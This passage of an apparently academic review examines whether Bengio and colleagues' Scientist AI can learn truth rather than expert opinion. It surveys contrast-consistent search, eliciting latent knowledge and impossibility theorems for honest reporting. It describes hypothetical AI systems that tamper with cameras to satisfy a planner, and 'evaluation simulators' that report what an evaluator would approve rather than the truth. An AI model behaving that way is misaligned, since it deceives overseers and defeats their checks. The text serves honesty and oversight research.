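Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically give facts a central role. They call this *factual latent dominance*. They reason that states of the world generally cause beliefs, which then cause statements. A model that includes the facts can explain why people who have never met agree with each other, while one that treats statements as basic has to account for each context separately.

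In an invented example, ten authors judge a thousand compounds, half of which are safe, and each author independently gets 90 percent of them right. A model that treats the verdicts as unrelated needs ten bits per compound to encode them. A model with a variable for safety needs one bit for that variable and about 0.47 bits for each author's verdict, because the verdict usually matches it. The total is about 5.7 bits per compound, which saves about 4,300 bits over the whole list. Describing the extra variable and the authors' error rates takes far fewer bits than that.

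The saving would be just as large if each author had copied the manufacturer's verdicts with a 10 percent error rate. A false belief from a single source can explain the authors' agreement as compactly as a fact can.

Other evidence can distinguish the two. The Flat Earth Society's doctrine explains what its members write, but not time zones, satellite orbits or the Earth's shadow on the Moon. A round Earth explains those, and the members' psychology explains their statements. The manufacturer's verdict can explain documents about compound C, but the compound's toxicity can also explain hospital admissions. The case for factual latent dominance is therefore strong for claims with many measurable consequences. It is much weaker for the motives of a dead politician, which may have left few traces besides what people wrote about them.

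Even where measurements exist, a separate truth variable has to explain enough of them to justify its added complexity. The Predictor already needs a good model of people's beliefs to predict communication acts, so the simplest way to satisfy the rule about "*x* is true" is to set the truth variable equal to what well-informed people believe. In the earlier example with three models, a hundred tests provided about 11 bits of evidence that the speakers made mistakes. If describing how they went wrong took 100 extra bits, the evidence would outweigh that added complexity only after about 900 tests.

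A large data set makes it easier to justify the complexity that an account of human error adds to the model. People misread instruments, copy errors and defend their interests in chemistry as well as in economics. If one general account works for the whole data set, the model needs to include it only once, and measurements from the natural sciences can provide enough evidence to justify it. The model can then apply the same account to fields with few measurements. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, but it assumes that errors in one field are a good guide to errors in another. Toxicologists' mistakes come to light in failed experiments, so they may be a poor guide to the mistakes of historians, which may never be exposed.

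The causal premise has exceptions too. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, so the statement causes the fact. Records of past events also do not always show which event caused which. Bengio and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring causes to precede effects, and the data can include the results of experiments. They acknowledge that some causal models will remain indistinguishable. For example, the data cannot show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. That ambiguity is harmless because both models give the right mass, but a model that confused being safe with being believed safe would give wrong answers.

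### Consistency and shared vocabulary

Facts have to be consistent with one another, but two people's statements can contradict each other and still both be recorded correctly. Bengio and colleagues argue that this gives factual variables an advantage, because settling one fact constrains many others throughout the data.

Consistency helps to separate truth from majority opinion. Suppose one toxicologist believes compound C is stable and non-toxic, a second believes it is stable but toxic, and a third believes it is non-toxic but unstable. Most of them believe it is stable, and most believe it is non-toxic, but only one believes it is both. A variable that followed the majority on all three questions would be logically inconsistent. But a single careful source can be consistent and still wrong, so a consistency check would not rule out a variable that followed it.

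The remaining argument concerns language. The words "compound C is safe" express both the fact and the content of somebody's claim, so the most compact solution is to learn one representation for both. The variable should then get its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and deductions. Bengio and colleagues call this *semantic anchoring*. They expect a variable with some other, hidden meaning to make the model longer, so it would have to explain the data better to make up for the added length.

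Semantic anchoring is a good reason to expect the variable to concern the safety of compound C rather than, say, its price, but a weaker reason to expect it to follow truth rather than belief. "Informed people believe that compound C is safe" contains all the words of "compound C is safe", and translation preserves claims about beliefs as well as it preserves claims about facts. The penalty for a hidden meaning is also small if every variable shares it. A peculiar meaning for compound C alone would require a special exception, but "treat every factual statement as a statement about what informed people believe" is one short rule.

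The paper recognises part of this difficulty. It cites what existing language models can do as evidence that the Predictor will understand language, but adds that understanding language does not guarantee that a factual latent refers to the right thing.

### Biases, assumptions and supervision

The proposal has both inductive biases and supervision, so it does not conflict with the 2019 theorem. It also relies on assumptions about the data, and these can be false however well the Predictor learns.

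| Ingredient | Type | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, program outputs and proofs in factual syntax | Supervision | Claims of kinds that nobody has measured or proved |
| Source, venue and date of each communication act | Weak supervision | Whether the source was right |
| A required latent for "*x* is true" | Inductive bias | The value and meaning of that latent |
| A preference for short causal models | Inductive bias | Whether the shortest explanation is a fact or a shared error |
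| One representation for the same words | Inductive bias | Whether it follows truth or informed belief |
| States of the world generally cause beliefs | Assumption about the data | Beliefs that arise from copying, interest or habit |
| Facts constrain one another | Assumption about the data | False accounts that are consistent |
| The data eventually reveal all that observable variables can show about the causal model | Assumption about the data | Causal models that differ only in unobservable variables |

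The source and date resemble the context variable in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem gives no guarantee here, because a data sheet can contain the same text whether or not the compound is safe.

Only the factual observations show directly whether a claim is true. They can serve as anchor records if the engineers know how reliable the observations are without relying on what people say. The rest of the table helps the model extend what it learns from them to other claims.

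### What the accuracy guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor approaches the behaviour of the ideal posterior on observable statements whose truth can be deduced from the data. They treat both as *confidence classifiers*, which output "true" if the probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise.

A statement is *deducible* if the evidence gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Theorems and program outputs can qualify. No number of data sheets makes "Compound C is safe" deducible if the prior allows that they could all be wrong. Even repeated tests with a 95 percent accurate instrument can only bring the probability close to 0 or 1. The paper notes that the guarantee does not apply to most statements.

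To extend it, the paper replaces uncertain statements with statements about their probability. We may not know whether compound C is safe, but "the posterior probability that compound C is safe is between 0.90 and 0.95" is a mathematical claim with a definite answer. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.01, an estimate between 0.91 and 0.94 confirms the claim.

This shows only that the Predictor can report the posterior correctly. The training objective has a unique minimum only for a given prior, so that uniqueness does not establish identifiability. Suppose one prior connects the variable "compound C is safe" to the compound's chemistry, while another connects it to the beliefs of toxicologists. Both may predict the records equally well. Each prior has its own posterior, and a Predictor could match either one perfectly. The paper therefore lists adequate semantics as a separate assumption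 in its overall claim of accuracy.

A second result, on *epistemic caution*, has the same limitation. It concerns cases where the Predictor is much more confident than the posterior, for example giving a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. The paper shows these cases become vanishingly rare if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives. But the posterior itself could still be overconfident if it equates agreement with truth.

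### When the meaning of a variable is uncertain

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that factual syntax may fail in fields where the data contain almost no facts. They reply that the Predictor trains on the required truth variables in every field, and that medical observations, replicated measurements and verified proofs train the factual syntax directly. Where anchoring remains weak, they want the Predictor to express uncertainty or the system to withhold its answer.

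Uncertainty of this kind could be very useful in a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. Suppose a question about harm could refer either to compound C itself or to expert opinion about it, and the Predictor assigns equal probability to each reading. If the probability of harm is 40 percent on the first reading and zero on the second, the average is 20 percent, so a guardrail that blocked anything above 1 percent would still block the action. The Predictor does not have to identify the correct reading, but it must assign that reading some probability.

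The paper calls this property *semantic coverage* and assumes that enough data and computation will produce it. But a Predictor that had completely merged safety with expert opinion would have only the expert-opinion reading. It would report zero risk, and its answer would not reveal the ambiguity.

A further reply, from the safety argument, is that isolated misunderstandings are not enough to cause the harms it considers. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge a hundred conversational turns with each of a hundred users to cause them severe harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all ten thousand errors. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, since its theorem does not assume independence.

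Errors from mistaking expert opinion for truth would not be independent. If psychiatrists shared a false belief about what is safe to tell patients, the same mistake could affect every conversation. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it would not count the resulting harm if the posterior reflected the psychiatrists' belief. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the posterior will capture the relevant hazards.

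### The reply on eliciting latent knowledge

Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry that a model may not report what it has inferred. They say that Scientist AI has to express its latent variables as statements that people can read and query. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement in an explanation, and those probabilities affect the final answer. If an explanation sounds plausible but does not support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training will penalise the inconsistency.

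In his 2025 talk, Bengio claimed only a partial solution, in which users could trust the system's confident answers but the system might fail to report something it could have deduced. He considered this sufficient for safety because a guardrail can block an action whenever the system is unsure that the action is harmless.

The 2026 paper concedes that the problem is only partly solved. The network might contain information it cannot express in statements, and a hidden process might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The paper argues that distortions large enough to be dangerous would be rare and raise the training loss.

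That reply addresses concealment, but a variable with the wrong meaning can mislead people without concealing anything. If the variable labeled "compound C is safe" tracks expert opinion instead of safety, the Predictor's explanations may be readable and consistent, but its confident answers will still be wrong whenever the experts are confident and wrong. Bengio's argument for trusting confident answers does not rule this out, because it concerns deducible statements in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

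### Tests and experiments

Bengio and colleagues describe factual latent dominance and adequate semantics as premises that need empirical validation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper proposes several tests, but a variable that follows expert opinion could pass most of them.

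| Proposed test | Would a variable that follows expert opinion pass? |
|---|---|
| Inspect the Explainer's samples for factual latents | Yes, because the labels would look the same |
| Compare factual queries with queries about what someone would say | Yes, if that person disagrees with the experts |
| Rephrase or translate the statement | Yes |
| Check contradictions and logical consequences | Usually, if expert opinion is consistent |
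| Use factual syntax for kinds of statements that appear mostly as communication acts in training | Yes, unless the test includes claims on which the experts are wrong |

The last of these could become a decisive test if the researchers chose claims that experts once got wrong and later measurements settled. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid before researchers found that a bacterium causes many of them. A Predictor trained only on records from before that discovery would not have to give the right answer to pass. But if it treated the question as being about ulcers rather than about doctors' opinions, its answer should be less confident than the doctors were wherever their evidence was weak.

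In his talk, Bengio also suggested checking whether the latent variables have the same meanings that an ordinary language model would give them. This could detect a variable that had drifted to another subject. It would be less useful for separating truth from belief, because the language model would itself have learned from what people say.

Published evidence is scarce. Fornasiere and colleagues write that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental paper, which found that language models can detect artificial disturbances to their internal activity but did not test contextualization or truth latents. The page is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 safety paper.

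Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero needs to show, with small or fine-tuned models, that its method improves honesty without reducing capability at the same model size. The 2026 paper also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data as a comparison. Either experiment could show whether the method makes models more accurate, but it would have to include claims on which most of the training text is wrong to show that the models had learned a separate truth latent.

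## The case that truth stays underdetermined

Bengio and colleagues expect the consistency of facts to help separate truth from what people say. Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to find truth in language models using consistency alone in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They looked for a signal inside the network that met the consistency conditions that truth must meet. The results were promising, but a later proof showed that any yes-or-no property can meet those conditions.

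### Contrast-consistent search

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. If the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, its activations may differ between the two. A *probe* is a small classifier used to detect such a difference. Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, but the probe can then also learn the labellers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels.

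*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) needs a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is compound C safe?". It turns each question into two texts, *x⁺*, which ends with "Yes", and *x⁻*, which ends with "No". It then subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the probe could learn which word came last.

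The probe converts the activations *φ(x)* into a probability *p(x) = σ(θᵀφ(x) + b)*, where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to minimise the average over all questions of

*L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

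The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". The same ambiguity allowed Model 3 to exchange true and false. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also described how to decide in principle without labels, using statements joined with "and".

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for truth in a language model's activations without using labels. It relies on the hope that few other features in the model have the same consistency properties as truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, which covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with no worked examples (*zero-shot*), gave 67.2 percent after an adjustment that balanced the two answers. These averages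 exclude a model that had trained on nine of the ten data sets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so CCS missed much of the information in the activations.

A further test came closer to separating what a model represents from what it writes. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to make mistakes too. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this result comes from a single model.

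### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the optimal loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved two theorems about CCS. The first concerns any function *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question *q*. For questions about compounds, *h* could record whether the compound is safe, whether its manufacturer calls it safe, or whether its name contains the letter K. Consider a probe with

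*p(x⁺) = h(q)*  and  *p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)*

Substituting these into the loss gives

*[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0*

*min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0*

The second line holds because either *h(q)* or *1 − h(q)* is 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value. The probe's final answer, the average of *p(x⁺)* and *1 − p(x⁻)*, is *h(q)*. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and all of them reach this minimum.

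The outputs of a real probe are never exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probabilities in between. It states that any probe *p* can be converted into one with the same loss that gives the answers of any chosen classifier *g*. If *f* is the classifier that *p* produces, the new probe is

*p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]*,  where *a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a*

This formula keeps the outputs unchanged for questions on which *f* and *g* agree, and replaces each output *p* with 1 − *p* where they disagree. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of 0.75 (the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3), which means "yes". The replacements, 0.2 and 0.7, give 0.25, which means "no". The first term of the loss is 0.01 in both cases.

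The second term would change from 0.09 to 0.04, because the original loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no justification for this asymmetry, so they replaced the second term with *min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²*, which equals 0.04 in both cases.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. CCS uses linear probes, which may be unable to express most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the choice between features depends on inductive biases, such as the wording of the prompt and the optimisation algorithm. They compare this to Locatello and colleagues' 2019 theorem. In both cases, the objective cannot identify the right solution, but a favourable bias still might.

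### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features such methods select in three language models, T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL and Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS with two standard methods that also use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

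In one experiment, the researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of PCA, k-means and CCS fell to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. When the task was to classify texts by topic, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answers. The random words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions.

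The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Results were similar for most models and tasks, though T5-FLAN-XXL was affected only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In the third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's answer instead of stating it. It contained examples in which she identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she opposed capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they did well on the other texts. The probes that gave Alice's answers differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers,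 and so did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL.

The third experiment matters most for separating truth from assertion because the probes could not have copied Alice's answer from the prompt. It is also the least secure, since a later group failed to reproduce it on three other models. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the second experiment may only have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matched the word in Alice's opinion. The experiments therefore show that unsupervised probes can miss the right answer, but they are weaker evidence that the probes find someone's beliefs instead.

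Farquhar and colleagues also question whether consistency had much to do with the original success of CCS. PCA ignores consistency, but its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict. They cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA had been about 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments.

### Beliefs can pass every consistency test

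Adding more consistency tests would eliminate the random words. One such test is that a probe should not give "compound C is stable and non-toxic" a higher probability than "compound C is stable". But Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that these tests would not eliminate the beliefs of other people. Representing such beliefs would help a language model predict what people write, and beliefs have many of the same consistency properties as knowledge.

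The conjecture is easiest to see for someone whose beliefs are perfectly coherent. Suppose a toxicologist gives "compound C is safe" a probability of 0.8 and "compound C is not safe" a probability of 0.2, and all her other beliefs also follow the laws of probability. Her beliefs then form a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. The truth also corresponds to such a distribution, one that gives the actual world a probability of 1. Consistency tests check whether something is a probability distribution, so both pass. A test would need information about the actual world to tell them apart.

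Real people contradict themselves, so consistency tests can rule out some of them. These tests can also rule out majority opinion, as in the earlier example of the three toxicologists. But a model's representation of what a careful toxicologist would say could be more coherent than any actual toxicologist's views.

Burns suggested that only a few features would pass, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a language model. The number matters because, if only ten candidates remained, researchers could narrow them down with very little supervision by checking the answers to questions on which the candidates differ.

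### Newer unsupervised methods

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to remove many distractions. The method averages the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts for each question. This largely cancels out anything that differs between the two texts, including which one is true, and leaves what they share, such as the word "Banana". The method then clusters the questions by these averages and normalises each cluster separately. On the model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words, and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's stated opinion. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had, and could not reproduce the implied-opinion result.

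They state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. The averaging step may explain why. "Toxicologists would accept this answer" applies to only one text in each pair, just as "this answer is true" does, so it also cancels out of the average and the method leaves it for the probe to find. In a test on common misconceptions, CCS had an accuracy of about 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. The new method left this difference almost unchanged.

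Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replied to the criticism of CCS with a different approach, *internal coherence maximisation*. It has no probe. The algorithm searches for a set of labels *y₁, y₂, …* that maximises

*U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of inconsistencies)*

where *P* is the language model's own probability and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The search starts with a few random labels and then adds and revises labels one at a time.

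On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels was 90.9 percent accurate, compared with 92.0 percent for the same model trained on correct labels and 63.0 percent for CCS. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the three figures were 77.0, 78.1 and 67.0 percent. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained on high-quality human labels.

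The TruthfulQA result shows that the labels did not simply follow popular opinion, because many people get these questions wrong. It does not show whether the labels followed truth or informed opinion, since well-informed people have corrected the misconceptions behind these questions in print. A toxicologist's opinions would also be mutually predictable to a model that had read enough toxicology. The method works only for concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

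*Prominence* in this sense is an inductive bias that comes from training on human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explicitly treats the pretrained model as a prior and describes the complete process as semi-supervised. The success of coherence methods is therefore compatible with the impossibility results. It shows that pretraining often supplies a helpful bias, but not what that bias favours where truth and informed opinion differ.

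In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data with a feature that might be more prominent than truth. The models had to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems, and each prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. Almost every method sorted statements from a fact-checking website more by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

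The methods were also overconfident. None was much more confident about mathematics than about political value judgements, which have no factual answer. Combining several methods only partly helped, and cluster normalisation, which the group tried on some of the data, did not change its conclusions. The group used two Llama models from 2024 and did not test methods that retrain the model, like Wen and colleagues' method. But it did test a prompting method that needs less compute and produces labels about as accurate as theirs.

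Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Unsupervised methods are most useful when nobody has the correct answers, and then nobody can see that the method has found the wrong feature.

CCS itself has not become more reliable. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) redefines consistency in relative terms and solves an equation to find consistent directions. The argument about beliefs still applies to these directions because they are chosen for consistency. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually beats chance when there is no earlier conversation. After a long conversation, it usually does worse than chance on questions related to that conversation, which means its answers tend to be reversed rather than random.

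### The direct translator and the human simulator

The CCS objective does not specify which feature to find. Feedback on a model's answers may not fix this, although it seems to identify the right ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has to represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but people who watch the footage will not see the tampering.

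Suppose engineers train a *reporter*, a component that uses the model's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which reports what the model represents about the vault, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers whenever people can judge correctly, so engineers cannot use feedback on those cases to tell them apart.

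The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes attempts to penalise the human simulator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, on the assumption that a human simulator would make little use of it. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state but reveal nothing about the tampering. If simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the model's state, so is this trick, and a preference for simple or fast reporters would still favour it over a reporter that translates the state.

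### The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this problem into mathematics. They describe the world with a causal diagram that includes the system's answer *D*, an evaluator's judgement *E* and a variable *Y* that the question asks about. The system has its own model of the world, *Mᴬ*, and some observations *o*. Its answer *y* is *honest* if no other value is more probable according to that model:

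*P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o)  for every ŷ, with P taken from Mᴬ*

An honest answer can be false if the system is misinformed. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers are true if the system is capable enough and its observations determine *Y*.

An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider right. It generalises the human simulator, because the evaluator may be an automated process.

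In one example, a system learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, using feedback from a human engineer. The engineer makes *learnable mistakes* if the system's best guess about the engineer's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about whether the code is correct. Theorem 5.1 shows that, with such an engineer, every system that maximises its reward is an evaluation simulator.

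Suppose the engineer approves 80 percent of programs that contain a certain timing bug. A system that recognises the bug will earn the reward 80 percent of the time if it answers "correct", but only 20 percent of the time if it answers "incorrect", which is the honest answer. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer misjudged 5 percent of all programs at random, the honest answer would still match the verdict 95 percent of the time.

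Theorem 5.2 assumes much better feedback. The engineer makes no mistakes during training, but would make some on other programs, such as ones with bugs designed to be hard to notice. The theorem states that training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer about the code with the goal of giving the engineer's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so a system that perfectly pursues either one answers every training question correctly. The goals lead to different answers only on the deceptive programs. More examples of the kind the engineer can judge would not distinguish the two goals, because each correct label is also the label the engineer would give.

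### What indifference excludes

Theorem 5.2 applies only to training methods that are *indifferent* between all systems that perform optimally in training, meaning that the method might produce any of them. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, claiming that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

Real training probably favours one system over the other, since neural networks learn some functions more easily than others. The condition that training favours neither therefore excludes inductive bias, as the 2019 theorem does. This bias could favour either system. Predicting the engineer's verdict on a program may require modelling both the program and the engineer, so the honest answer could be simpler to learn. But if the program is very complicated and the engineer checks only a few obvious things, simulating the engineer could be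 simpler.

The formal definition also calls a method indifferent if it might produce either system "for all the developers know", so a method that always produced honest systems would still count as indifferent until someone could show that it did. The theorem therefore concerns what developers can be sure of and does not estimate how often training would go wrong. It shows that both systems exist and that feedback cannot distinguish them.

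Researchers can also try to create a favourable bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is, so that users can later ask for answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The training data contain no ideal evaluator, so success depends on how the model extrapolates from the imperfect ones.

### When the target is a posterior

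Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing the 2025 proposal. They reason that the definition of an agent is very broad, covering anything that responds to each possible situation with a rule for choosing answers, whether or not it has plans or acts in the world. A predictor that answers questions fits this definition.

But the theorems also assume that the system's objective is an evaluator's feedback, and Scientist AI has a different one. Its Predictor aims to match a Bayesian posterior, in which the engineer's verdict is a record of what the engineer said, not the correct answer. Suppose half of the programs of some kind are correct, and that the engineer approves 95 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the faulty ones. If the engineer approves a program, the posterior probability that it is correct is

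*(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61*

A system rewarded for agreeing with the engineer should answer "correct", while a system that aims for the posterior should answer 0.61 and loses accuracy if it repeats the verdict. Theorem 5.1 therefore does not apply to this second objective. Mistakes that the system can learn to predict become useful, because it can correct for them.

However, the engineer's approvals alone do not determine the figures of 95 and 60 percent, just as assertions alone did not determine how reliable the speakers were in the three earlier models. The ambiguity has moved from the system's goal to its prior. If the prior strongly favours an engineer who is always right, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will agree with the engineer, as an evaluation simulator does.

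The problem in Theorem 5.2 could also recur in a different form, because nobody can compute the exact posterior and check the Predictor against it everywhere. Two Predictors could agree on all the queries used in training but differ on others, where one approximates the posterior and the other predicts what the people who selected the factual observations would have accepted as fact. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by also training the Predictor on latent claims that nobody has labelled, so its training extends beyond claims people can check. Whether that is enough depends on how the network generalises.

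Rewarding accurate probabilities does not remove the problem. Friedl and colleagues discuss *proper scoring rules*, which give a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the probability it actually assigns. Scoring a forecast this way requires a known outcome. A weather forecast can be scored the next day, but a prediction about compound C cannot be scored if nobody has tested the compound. The theorems concern systems that give a single answer, so they do not directly cover a Predictor that reports probabilities.

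Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers share the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. An evaluation simulator in their framework can represent the code as faulty and report otherwise. A world model that had merged safety with expert opinion might have no separate representation of safety, so solving their problem would not separate the two.

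### The three impossibility results compared

| | Locatello and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues (Theorem 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner should find | The separate factors behind the data | A feature for truth inside a language model | A rule for giving honest answers |
| What it learns from | Unlimited data without labels | Pairs of opposite answers without labels | Feedback that is always correct during training |
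| What fits equally well | Variables that mix all the factors | Any yes-or-no feature | The evaluator's expected verdict |
| Main assumptions | Continuous, independent factors and an unrestricted decoder | The CCS loss and an unrestricted probe | Shared variables, an evaluator who errs outside training, and indifferent training |
| What the result excludes | A guarantee for arbitrary data without biases or supervision | A guarantee based on the CCS loss alone | Certainty that feedback will produce honesty |
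| What it leaves open | Restricted models and weak supervision | Helpful biases, other objectives and labels | Helpful biases, evaluators who do not err, and feedback on the system's internal workings |

The result about CCS is the narrowest, since it concerns one loss function, and its extension to other consistency tests is a conjecture. The other two results cover whole classes of methods. None of the three results deals specifically with a Bayesian world model whose truth latents are yes-or-no variables. The three models of the same speakers are a more direct demonstration for that case, although they describe a very simple, invented data set.

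The results also differ in how much supervision would help. In the experiments that followed the 2019 theorem, a hundred labelled images were often enough to find a good model. Under Theorem 5.2, even a million correct labels may not be enough, because they all come from cases where the evaluator's verdict matches the truth. The shortcut suggested for an early version of Scientist AI, using facts that 99.9 percent of people would accept, has the same limitation.

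## What language models' truth representations track

If Bengio and colleagues are right, a network trained on enough text should learn a variable for truth, not just one for what people commonly say. Nobody has built a complete Scientist AI, but researchers can inspect open language models, which also learn from human text.

Many language models have a *linear truth encoding*, a direction in activation space that separates true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why training would produce such a direction when nobody tells the model which sentences are true.

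### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Their explanation, the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this pattern in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event definitely happened, definitely did not, or was uncertain. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09 percent were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.090 percent, about twice as high.

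This is weaker support than it seems, because labels of this kind record how an article presents an event. In "the reactor did not explode", the explosion is labelled false even though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that articles that mention one non-event tend to mention others. It is plausible that writers who make one mistake also tend to make more, but the figures don't measure mistakes.

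### What a model gains by inferring truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by design. Every training example has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The subject *x* might be "the capital of France" and the attribute *y* "Paris", and *x′* and *y′* are a second such pair. Each subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g(x)*. For each example, the researchers draw a hidden bit *T*, which is 1 with probability *ρ*:

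- If *T* = 1, both attributes are correct, so *y = g(x)* and *y′ = g(x′)*.
- If *T* = 0, both attributes are random draws from the set *A* of all attributes.

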